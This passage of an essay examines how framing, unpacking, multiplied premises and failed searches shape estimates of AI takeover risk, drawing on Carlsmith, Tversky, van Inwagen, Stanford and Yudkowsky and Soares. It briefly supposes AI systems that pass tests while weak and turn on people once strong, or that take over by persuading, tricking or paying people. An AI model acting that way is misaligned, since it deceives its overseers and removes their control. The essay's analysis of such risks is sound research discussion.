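Participants should have noticed what was missing and moved those failures into "all other problems", raising that category to 46.8% (7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1). They put it at 14% and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience should have put it at 44.1% but put it at 21.5%, making only about half of the adjustment even though they knew that cars have ignition systems.

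In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason, even though leaving branches out of a diagram has no effect on the car. Similarly, if a description of an AI disaster leaves out most of the ways it could happen, people may judge the disaster itself less likely.

The missing causes may simply have failed to come to mind, but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two other explanations. People may have been unsure where a given cause belonged (ambiguity), or may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes (credibility). That trust would be reasonable if a car manufacturer had drawn the tree, but less reasonable for a list of AI dangers, because nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes to know the main causes.

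In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) offer a general account of such results. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Naming some of the cases a possibility covers, or "unpacking" it, makes it seem more likely. For example, people tend to give "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" a higher probability than "natural causes", though both cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternative makes the original possibility seem less likely.

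So a person's credence in AI catastrophe may depend on which outcome they have unpacked. It should rise if they break "catastrophe" down into engineered pandemics, military coups and a gradual loss of influence, and fall if they break "no catastrophe" down into slow technical progress, effective regulation and systems that do as people ask. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster sceptical of very high estimates, worries about a similar imbalance. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger, and no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. This is a reason to unpack the reassuring outcomes as thoroughly as the alarming ones, though it doesn't show that the danger is small.

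The effect of unpacking a danger also depends on what people add. Fischhoff and colleagues found that extra detail in a fault tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that type of problem seem more important. A list of ten briefly described dangers may therefore raise people's estimates more than a long description of one.

Edward Wisniewski and co-authors found that unpacking a category into atypical examples can also lower its judged probability. They think people interpret a category in terms of its typical members, so atypical examples make it seem narrower. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone, "for example with nano-bots", may make the danger sound less likely than if they gave no example.

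### Experts who imagine too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts do this on purpose. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about two decades of forecasts by political specialists, he describes exercises in which experts on Canada and Japan broke broad possibilities for those countries' futures into more specific ones, imagined how each might come about, and gave each a probability. Businesses and governments use such exercises to stop planners from assuming that the future will resemble the present.

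The experts' probabilities added up to more than one. Since the possibilities were mutually exclusive, at least some estimates must have been too high. The experts seem to have found each future believable on its own terms without lowering the others' probabilities enough.

The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, were more susceptible to detailed stories than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, and being willing to take an unfamiliar story seriously is usually a strength, but it hurt their forecasts when Tetlock gave them many stories.

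The experts' original estimates were not necessarily right either, since assigning 100% to three familiar futures is an error if five others are possible. The simplest correction after a scenario exercise is to scale the numbers down until they add up to 100%. If five mutually exclusive futures get 40%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%, the total is 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 brings the first down to about 27%. This makes the estimates consistent, but a future that happened to be split into two parts still gets too large a share.

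### Ten steps and twenty routes

Arguments about whether AI catastrophe is likely often depend on whether it is more like a plan that needs many things to go right or a machine that can break in many ways. Two calculations show how much this difference matters.

Suppose a disaster can only happen if ten steps all occur, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have occurred. The probability that all ten occur is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the disaster is unlikely even though each step is likely.

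Now suppose the disaster can happen by any of twenty independent routes, each with a 2% chance. The chance that a given route doesn't lead to disaster is 98%, and the chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The probability of the disaster is therefore about 33%, even though anyone who looked at a single route would probably dismiss that route.

Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. People would then tend to find a smooth story about how AI takes over too convincing, and the many dull ways a safety system could fail too unlikely.

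Both calculations are sensitive to their inputs. Raising each of the ten steps from 80% to 95% increases the answer from 11% to 60%. Lowering each of the twenty routes from 2% to 0.2% reduces the answer from 33% to 4%. Few people can tell whether their credence in an unprecedented event is 2% or 0.2%, so a long list of routes does not justify much confidence in the total.

The routes also have to be independent, and most routes to AI catastrophe aren't. Many of them depend on somebody building systems that can outmanoeuvre people and that pursue goals people don't share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such systems are built, and that each of the twenty routes then has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%. Adding another eighty routes would hardly raise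 it, because it can't exceed the 10% chance that the systems are built.

Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing how finely to divide the scenario. If they split the argument into fifty steps, a person who never gives a step more than 95% will end up with an overall probability below 8%. If they instead list a hundred independent routes to the outcome, someone who gives every route at least 1% will end up with at least 63%. The same future can often be described either way, since an AI takeover might need many steps to succeed, while keeping control of AI might need many safeguards to hold.

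### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he later more than doubled, came from a calculation like the first sum. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% |
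| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

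Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5.1%. If all six were 90%, the product would be 53%. So two people can both find every premise more likely than not, or nearly so, and still give the conclusion probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

Yudkowsky, whose essay on availability came up earlier, calls one way of misusing such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". He thinks people who multiply a series of probabilities usually end up with too low a number. They are reluctant to call any step almost certain. They also don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which would often make the next one much more likely. And they leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. His example is Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him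 about a 50% chance at each, which comes to roughly 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One case can't prove much, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But it illustrates the problem, because a candidate who had survived the first four stages would have been stronger than expected at the start.

According to Sempere, Nate Soares, another researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, has argued that Carlsmith's method is biased toward low estimates. Sempere felt that the people around him expected him to accept this and move on. He thinks breaking the argument into steps may produce low estimates because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several separate things to happen. He gives some probability to each explanation, but on balance he thinks the danger depends more on several things all happening than on any one of several being enough.

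He also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. He compares them to the argument that a tax on land value causes no economic inefficiency because nobody can produce more or less land. Many people have found this argument convincing, but it may fail in practice because someone has to measure what the land is worth. An argument about "power-seeking" or "alien values" could have a similar hidden weakness, and each additional step could introduce another.

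This is a good reply to anyone who treats the multiple stage fallacy as grounds for raising every probability. People may be too reluctant to say 95%, but that isn't a reason to believe that a particular step is 95% likely. If nobody can explain how AI systems would get from causing a trillion dollars of damage to controlling everything, that should lower our confidence in that step, though not to zero, because the premise covers every way of getting there, including ways nobody has thought of.

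Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we separate required steps from details. Carlsmith's premises are broad, and this particular argument fails if any of them is false. The blackmailed minister in the 2031 story is a detail, because AI systems could take over without her. By multiplying the probabilities of details, we can estimate how likely a story is, but we learn very little about the danger it illustrates. Yudkowsky's complaint about omitted routes is therefore strong against anyone who multiplies the probabilities of details, but weaker against Carlsmith, whose estimate leaves out only dangers that come after 2070 or don't involve AI systems seeking power.

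His complaint about earlier steps does apply to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which assumes that AI systems have already sought power on a huge scale. We would have learned that they were capable and that existing safeguards had failed, which is a reason to put its probability above 40%. But governments would also have noticed a trillion dollars of damage, and that is a reason to put it lower. The disagreement is over which effect would be larger, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

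Sempere suggests adding a question about whether the breakdown itself is sound. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that Carlsmith's six premises are a good way to divide up the problem. They accept his 5% estimate of the risk if the breakdown is sound, and would put the risk at 15% if it isn't. Overall, they estimate 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. The 15% is hard to justify because it covers dangers that nobody has described, but leaving the question out means assuming that the breakdown is certainly right. Sempere, who is sceptical of estimates of 80% or more, puts the risk at around 10%, which is above Carlsmith's original 5%.

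### Two dates for similar milestones

AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how a question divides up the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Some respondents gave dates for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others gave dates for when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

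An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. But the forecasts for them are 69 years apart. The forecast for tasks had moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey, and that smaller change attracted much more attention than this gap.

The questions about occupations differed from those about tasks in more than one word. They began with particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had respondents name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents had therefore just thought about the hardest cases when they gave a date for all occupations. This is unpacking too, but of what machines must be able to do, so it makes the milestone seem further away. "Every task" gives little detail, and respondents may have agreed to an early date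 without thinking of any particular task. The word "occupation" may also have made them think of laws and customers' preferences, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Respondents gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached than when asked how likely it was to be reached by a given year.

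None of this shows whether 2047 or 2116 is the better forecast. Asking the same person about both tasks and occupations would at least make the conflict easier to notice. When Tversky and Kahneman had students estimate how many men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. AI researchers who saw both questions might still disagree with each other about the date, but fewer of them would give inconsistent answers.

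## When is failing to picture a danger evidence against it?

An engineer who can't picture her bridge collapsing has better evidence that it won't collapse than a passer-by who can't picture it either. To see how much better, we can treat a failed search for ways a danger could happen as an observation, like a negative result on a medical test. Its strength as evidence depends on how often people would find nothing if the danger were real and how often they would find nothing if it weren't.

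### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change our credence in a claim. In odds form, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose some researchers have a 10% credence that a danger is real, meaning that the disaster would happen unless somebody took precautions. They spend a year looking for a convincing route to it. If the danger is real, a search like theirs finds one 90% of the time. If it isn't, they still find one 20% of the time, because clever people can write convincing stories about things that would never happen. This time they find nothing. The probability of that was 10% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/8. The odds go from 1 to 9 down to 1 to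 72:

P(real, given no route found) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%

Now suppose the searchers are much worse at this kind of problem, and would find a route only 30% of the time if the danger were real. They still have a 20% chance of finding a convincing one if it isn't. Failure now has a probability of 70% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't:

P(real, given no route found) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.79 ≈ 8.9%

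Both groups would report that they looked hard and found no route, but the first should nearly stop worrying, while the second should hardly change its mind.

On the same numbers, finding a route should raise the good searchers' credence to 33% and the poor searchers' to about 14%. Before the search, the average of the credences a group might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal its current credence. For the good searchers that average is 0.27 × 33.3% + 0.73 × 1.4%, which is 10%. So anyone who would be reassured by a failed search must be prepared to worry more after a successful one. A sceptic who dismisses every detailed takeover story as fiction has no grounds for taking comfort when people can't produce one. And someone who grows more worried with each new scenario should become a little less worried when a serious attempt to write one fails.

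It also matters how easily the searchers come up with stories. A group of novelists who could write a convincing route to almost anything might succeed for 95% of real dangers and 90% of unreal ones. Their success would barely raise a 10% credence in a danger, to 10.5%. Their failure would be rare, but it would roughly halve that credence, to 5.3%.

### Listening for a dead beacon

In these examples the searchers know how good their search is. Real searchers can be wrong about that, sometimes badly.

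In June 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic. Search teams listened for the wreck's acoustic beacons and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), by the analysts who later mapped the wreck's likely location, reports that it lay in an area those teams had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed. One commentator, in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), notes that four searches failed before one succeeded, and that the successful one did not rule out the area where the others had heard nothing. The successful search also used different technology, began in the middle of the analysts' high-probability area, and found the wreck quickly.

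An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of this mistake. Suppose the searchers think there is a 50% chance that the wreck is in a certain patch of sea, and that listening there would detect a working beacon 90% of the time. If they assume that a beacon works, silence lowers their credence to 9%, and they will sensibly search elsewhere. If they allow a one in four chance that both beacons are dead, the probability of silence even if the wreck is there is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5%. Their credence then falls only to about 25%, and the patch may still be one of the best places to look.

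More listening wouldn't help much, because a dead beacon sends no signal. Imagination has the same limit. Suppose there is a one in four chance that people today can't think of the relevant kind of route, and that otherwise they would be certain to find it. Then, with the earlier 10% credence and 20% false alarm rate, a failed search can't lower the credence below about 3.4%.

Adding searchers has the same problem. If ten groups of poor searchers fail independently, the credence falls from 10% to 2.8%. If they all fail because of the same blind spot, nine of the failures add no evidence and the credence falls only to 8.9%. People who think about AI risk have often read the same books and blog posts, and many of the sceptics know each other too, so the true figure is probably closer to 8.9%.

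### What makes the search a good one

How much failing to picture a danger counts against it depends first on how familiar its mechanisms are. The engineer knows how steel cables stretch, corrode and snap, so any collapse she needs to find combines things she already understands. David Hume thought that people learn what causes what only from experience, not by reasoning alone. If he was even roughly right, a search will find far more of the possible dangers when their mechanisms are familiar. An AI takeover would involve familiar mechanisms, such as fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers, but also the unfamiliar behaviour of a system far more capable than any person.

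The search also has to be serious. Of course it should be long, but the searchers also have to look where the danger would be. They should consider particular routes to the danger one by one and ask specialists what would stop each, as analysts at the research organisation RAND did for human extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review of the academic writing on existential risk from AI, *AI going rogue?* (2026), shows how hard it is to judge a search's quality. They found 233 entries in two large databases and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. They concluded that the claims were often bold and unsubstantiated, and that few papers considered infrastructure, politics or how people would respond. This is a fair complaint about those papers, but they left out blogs, books and other work without peer review, which they note dominate the debate. If the most detailed scenarios are in that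 material, the review would have missed them.

They also say that the possible futures are too uncertain to reduce to a manageable number of scenarios, and that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. They mean this as a criticism of people who warn about AI, and it does count against anyone who gives a precise estimate of the risk. But if there are that many possibilities, checking some of them and finding no danger can't be very reassuring either.

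People searching for dangers also need feedback on how often they miss them. An engineer has seen designs fail in tests and knows how often she was wrong to think a failure couldn't happen. Without similar feedback, people can't tell whether they find 90% of real dangers or 30%. Nobody has had feedback on predictions of AI takeover. People who try to make existing AI systems misbehave do get feedback, often within minutes, so their failure to find a danger is stronger evidence against it, though mostly for those systems.

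Finally, failing to picture a danger is weaker evidence against it when the danger is intelligent. Unlike a flood, an intelligent opponent will choose the part of the wall that the engineers forgot to inspect. If defenders block every route they can think of, any successful attack will come by one they missed, so they would fail to find more routes whether or not they were safe. Even a strong chess player can't predict which moves an engine will use to beat her. This only applies if the system can act on its intelligence, though. The chess engine on a phone plays better than any person, but it can only output chess moves, so we can be confident that it won't take over a government.

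### Not trying, failing and seeing a reason

People say "I can't imagine it" when they haven't tried, when they have tried and failed, and when they have seen something that would prevent it. These three cases provide very different evidence. The table again starts from a credence of 10%, and all the figures are illustrative.

| What has happened | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Credence afterwards |
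|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked, so nobody found a route | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Poor searchers looked and found none | 70% | 80% | 8.9% |
| Good searchers looked and found none | 10% | 80% | 1.4% |
| An expert saw what seems to be a reason it can't happen | 2% | 40% | 0.6% |

Carlsmith's early "blank" about AI belongs in the top row because he hadn't tried to fill it. The engineer belongs in the bottom row because knowing the strength of the cables let her dismiss a hundred possible collapses together, though she may never have considered each one. The last figure isn't zero because experts' reasons sometimes turn out to be mistaken.

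Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions in studying the related question of whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. They usually mean "possible" in a very broad sense, so that flying pigs are possible if there is any way the world could have been in which pigs fly. Most of the dispute about AI is instead over what is likely. But both debates depend on what people learn when they try to imagine something and fail.

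Stephen Yablo's influential 1993 account, quoted in *Modal epistemology made concrete*, counts something as conceivable for me if I can "imagine a world that I take to verify" it. Failing to imagine such a world doesn't make the thing inconceivable. For Yablo, I find something inconceivable only if every world I can imagine strikes me as one in which it is false. A round square is inconceivable in this sense, because any shape I imagine is plainly not both round and square.

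Many things are neither conceivable nor inconceivable. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Nobody can imagine a particular even number and see that it breaks the rule, but nobody can see that every even number obeys it either. Many people are in the same position with AI catastrophe. They can't tell a story in which it clearly happens, and they can't see that every story must end some other way. They can fairly say that they have failed to conceive of it, which is much weaker than saying that it is inconceivable.

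The effect of not trying depends on what "conceive" means. *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* (2005) describes a rival account that doesn't involve images. On this account, someone conceives that Al Gore will win the 2008 election by considering the claim, noticing no contradiction and concluding that it is possible. They would find it inconceivable if they noticed a contradiction. Someone who has barely thought about AI takeover will therefore call it conceivable on this account, but unimaginable if asked to picture it, and neither answer is evidence about AI.

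### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts that people can tell what is possible once they get far from everyday matters. He compares this to judging distance by eye, according to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), a blog summary of his 1998 paper. People are good at telling how far away a tree is, but before modern science they trusted the same ability to judge the distance of the Sun and stars, and were confidently wrong. He thinks we know that a table could have been two feet to the left, but not whether transparent iron is possible.

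Van Inwagen argues that to imagine transparent iron, we would need to work at the level of detail of physicists who study the structure of solids. We can easily picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass. But nothing in that scene rules out a joke or an attempt to deceive the public, so we haven't imagined the iron itself.

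Vivid AI scenarios can leave out how the machine would succeed, which is a serious problem. When a film shows a machine that "hacks the defence network" while officers shout at blank screens, the viewer pictures people reacting to a takeover but learns almost nothing about whether the machine could carry one out. Our ability or inability to picture such scenes shouldn't count as evidence about whether we can find a way for a takeover to happen.

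Van Inwagen also explains why philosophers are so confident about remote possibilities. They see that a contradiction shows something to be impossible, and wrongly infer that anything without one must be possible. He compares this to using a map that marks some islands "uninhabitable", whose maker doesn't claim to have marked them all. Even if every mark is correct, we would be foolish to sail to an unmarked island expecting to live there. The blog summary includes another example, from Alvin Plantinga. The statement that some prime number is a prime minister contains no formal contradiction, but it could not be true.

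The fact that nobody has shown AI takeover to be impossible gives us little reason to believe in it. But if someone describes a few ways AI could be dangerous, and doesn't claim to have described them all, a sceptic shouldn't treat every other scenario as safe.

The most common objection to van Inwagen is that he asks for too much detail. *Modal epistemology made concrete* argues that this demand would also undermine ordinary judgments. I know I could have missed my train this morning even though I can't describe the position of every passenger. It suggests filling in the missing details by analogy with cases we know. That works well for trains, but most of the disagreement about AI is over which analogy to use (a new tool, a new species, a rival state).

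In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object instead that van Inwagen's argument depends on there being such things as possible worlds, which is far from obvious. They prefer a method from Timothy Williamson, in which we suppose that something is true, work out what would follow, and see whether we reach a contradiction. They think that failing to reach one can be evidence that there is none, even though one could lie just beyond where we stopped. With a very simple theory, we may know where any contradiction would have to turn up, so not finding one there shows that the theory is consistent. With a complicated theory, a long record of failed attempts to refute it can still be strong evidence that it is consistent.

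Failing to find a contradiction in a scenario counts in favour of its being possible, while failing to find a way for a danger to come about counts against the danger. In both cases, the test is whether the search would have found the contradiction or the way if there were one.

They also explain why remote cases are harder to imagine. When I imagine drinking one more cup of coffee today, I can leave nearly everything else as it is, including the laws of nature, the national borders and the building I'm in. The further a supposition is from the actual world, the fewer of these facts I can keep. Strangeness alone doesn't make a case hard to imagine. We can imagine in some detail a universe containing only two metal spheres orbiting each other, because we know how metal spheres behave. This is much harder if the laws of nature are different too.

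By this measure, an AI catastrophe in 2060 is less remote than it may feel, because physics will be the same, people will still need food and machines will still need power. But we can't assume that who runs what, how people get their information or what most work consists of will stay the same, and a realistic route to catastrophe would depend on these things. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that claims about remote possibilities are hard to know, and criticise van Inwagen for inferring from this that they are impossible to know. Claims about AI catastrophe also seem hard, but not impossible, to know.

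### Alternatives nobody thought of

The strongest evidence that serious, intelligent searchers miss things comes from the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of alternatives that fitted their evidence at least as well and that later scientists adopted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

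His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, which Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused their children's, and didn't consider that some shared material might cause both. Francis Galton didn't consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others around it. August Weismann didn't conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep complete, identical copies of an organism's hereditary information, as most cells in our bodies do.

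Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which someone lists the possible explanations, rules out all but one and accepts what is left. This works only if the list contains all the plausible candidates. People reason the same way about dangers when they list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, find an obstacle to each and conclude that it won't happen. If Darwin could miss an important alternative in his own subject after decades of work, a committee could easily miss one in a new subject.

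Philosophers have replied to Stanford in several ways, and the replies bear on AI differently.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Kyle Stanford has shown only that individual scientists fail to think of alternative theories, not that science as a whole does. Other scientists thought of the alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann missed, fairly quickly by historical standards, and there are now many more scientists. This is encouraging about what people will eventually understand about AI, but less so if they need to understand it before someone builds a dangerous system, because "fairly quickly" meant decades. Biologists could also run experiments in the meantime, and a mistaken theory of heredity didn't stop them from trying again.

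Ruhmkorff argues that even if scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, it doesn't follow that there are alternatives to notice. He also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. Scientists later replaced every theory Stanford examines in detail, so in each case there was something better that the theory's author had missed. Nobody can add today's theories to the sample, since nobody can show that they have no unconceived rivals. Lists of unforeseen disasters are biased in the same way, because they leave out the disasters that nobody foresaw and that never happened.

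Ruhmkorff's point is probably the most important one for thin scenarios, and the arithmetic supports it. When the searchers turned out to be bad at searching, the credence stayed close to 10%. Showing that human imagination is unreliable removes a reason for comfort, but any reason for alarm has to come from the arguments that produced the 10%. Stanford himself says that the bare possibility of an unknown rival is no reason to doubt a theory. Likewise, the bare possibility of a route nobody has thought of is no reason for alarm, because it exists for every danger, however implausible.

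*Inconceivable support relations*, another reply, challenges Stanford's claim that the evidence supports the unconceived theories as well as the accepted ones. If the evidence supports the unconceived theories less well, we can trust a well-supported theory without having thought of every rival. Similarly, we could trust an AI safety measure without listing every attack if there were enough evidence that it worked. We trust some locks and ciphers this way, but only after many people spent years trying to break them.

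Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists miss alternatives and thinks this should surprise no one. He is more concerned with which parts of a theory will survive when a better one replaces it. He thinks the most likely are those supported by causal knowledge detailed enough to let people manipulate something systematically. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron for over a century, but they all believed in negative charge and could manipulate it in the laboratory.

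We can judge a supposed reason why a danger can't happen by whether it rests on detailed causal knowledge. The claim that an AI system will stop without electricity rests on causal knowledge that engineers use every day, and a cleverer machine won't change it. The conclusion that we can therefore always switch the system off also depends on whether people would notice in time, whether they would agree to do it, and whether copies were running elsewhere. Nobody has detailed causal knowledge of how that would go.

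### Two people who can't picture it

Suppose Maria says she can't picture how AI would cause a catastrophe, and Tom says he can't picture how people would avoid one. Many people accept one of these as a good argument and dismiss the other as a lack of imagination.

Suppose Maria and Tom each start with 50% credence in catastrophe, and both are poor at finding convincing routes to either outcome. Maria would find a convincing route to catastrophe 30% of the time if catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if not. She fails, and her credence in catastrophe falls to 47%. Tom would find a convincing route to safety 30% of the time if things were going to go well and 20% of the time if not. He fails too, and his credence in catastrophe rises to 53%. Someone who tries both and fails at both should return to 50%, assuming the two failures are independent. Many people who have thought about the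 question are probably in this position, since they can't picture either outcome in any detail.

Maria is trying to predict what a system cleverer than her would do, which is obviously difficult. Tom has much the same difficulty. If people do keep control of AI, it may be because of inventions by researchers who know far more than he does, working over many years and perhaps with help from AI systems. We would probably expect him to fail to think of those inventions this afternoon, whether or not they are coming. Safety could also come about undramatically, just as a loss of control could happen gradually, if the systems keep doing more or less what people ask.

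Each of them might also offer a reason, which would deserve some weight but wouldn't cover every case. Maria may say that software has no hands. That rules out some routes, but a system could still get people to act for it by paying, persuading or tricking them. Tom may say that a system could pass every test while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. That is a good reason to distrust tests of behaviour, but a much weaker reason to distrust methods that look at a system's inner workings or keep it from becoming strong.

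Maria and Tom should also be careful about scenarios that are easy to picture. Maria may imagine a company announcing to applause that its new system is safe, followed by years of prosperity. Van Inwagen would ask what in that scene shows that the system is safe and not merely well behaved so far. Tom may be gripped by a story in which the machine "finds a way" past every defence, but the story doesn't say what that way is, which is what he needed to imagine.

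Their failures would be stronger evidence if they had tried harder. Maria could spend a year trying to design a takeover, with people who run power grids and banks telling her which steps wouldn't work. Tom could spend a year on a plan for keeping control and ask security engineers to find its flaws. If Maria still had no workable plan, and had learned from her advisers why the steps kept failing, she could reasonably go well below 47%. Tom could likewise move his estimate well in the other direction if his plans kept failing and he had learned why.

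## Can an outcome be predicted when the path to it cannot be described?

Someone who can't think of a workable plan for an AI takeover may still be able to predict that one would succeed. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't say which piece will trap her king, or when, but she should expect to lose. If people facing a far more capable AI would be in her position, their inability to describe how it would win is little reason to think that it wouldn't.

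Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He isn't good enough at chess to predict different moves for the former world champion Garry Kasparov and for an ordinary grandmaster. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. So his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about who will win, and he would have to reconsider it if Kasparov kept losing.

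His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will get there, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city. He can be this confident only if he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

The beginner should not expect to predict the program's moves. If she could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people learn how strong a chess program is, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. The related article *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a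 superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

*Vingean uncertainty* also shows that confidence about the result needn't come from predictions about the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the beginner, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. Suppose another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her prediction of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. She should suspect a trap if Deep Blue leaves a bishop undefended, but take the bishop if RandomBlue does. This is because she knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, and her move probabilities don't include that information.

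People can sometimes predict a result even when they can't describe how it will come about. How much this helps in predicting outcomes with AI depends on how closely an AI takeover would resemble a game of chess.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this kind of reasoning throughout *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Steven Adler explains in his review that they separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". It is hard to call how someone will build superintelligence or what steps it would take against people, because small changes in the world could drastically alter the answers. Easy calls are about where things end up. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water even though nobody can track its molecules, and the chess engine Stockfish will beat nearly anyone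 who plays it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's one easy call as the claim that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

The book does contain a story about an AI called Sable. An online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, calls the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the real future would be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would find confusing and hard to believe. Someone explaining social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, would have had the same problem. They set their story as early as they could, mainly because a story set close to the present is easier to write. They list other ways it could begin. In one, progress stalls for years before a breakthrough. In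 another, there is no breakthrough, and AI systems take on more and more of the economy while people patch each problem as it appears.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing, because readers would see many different routes arriving at the same place. But more stories would help less if the same two people decided how every one ended. Stories by people who disagree with them would be more informative, and in the supplement they invite unpersuaded readers to try writing some. They report that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align (that is, to give the goals its makers intend) or unrealistically powerless. But the two sides disagree mostly about whether those things are unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, since they say their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the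 details of the story. A mistake in the Sable story therefore doesn't refute them, and readers have no extra reason to agree with them because they find the story gripping.

Predictions about ice and chess also rest on experience that we don't have with superintelligence. Everyone has seen ice melt, and physicists know why it does. The beginner knows that the chess program has beaten thousands of people like her. But nobody has seen people lose or keep control of a superintelligence, so anyone who calls the outcome easy to predict needs a very good theory to make up for that.

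### How much like chess is it?

Chess has fixed rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Outside a game, people don't know all the available moves, which could make a clever system more dangerous because it might do things nobody had thought to forbid. People also have more options than a chess player, since they can refuse to start, change the rules halfway through or bring in other people.

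Skill also matters more in some settings than in others. Two adults who know noughts and crosses will always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against them. *Vingean uncertainty* accepts that the argument can fail in domains this simple and closed. It can also fail in some complicated ones. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between discs, where any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom is then as large as a disc, so no amount of intelligence would let anyone predict the thirteenth bounce.

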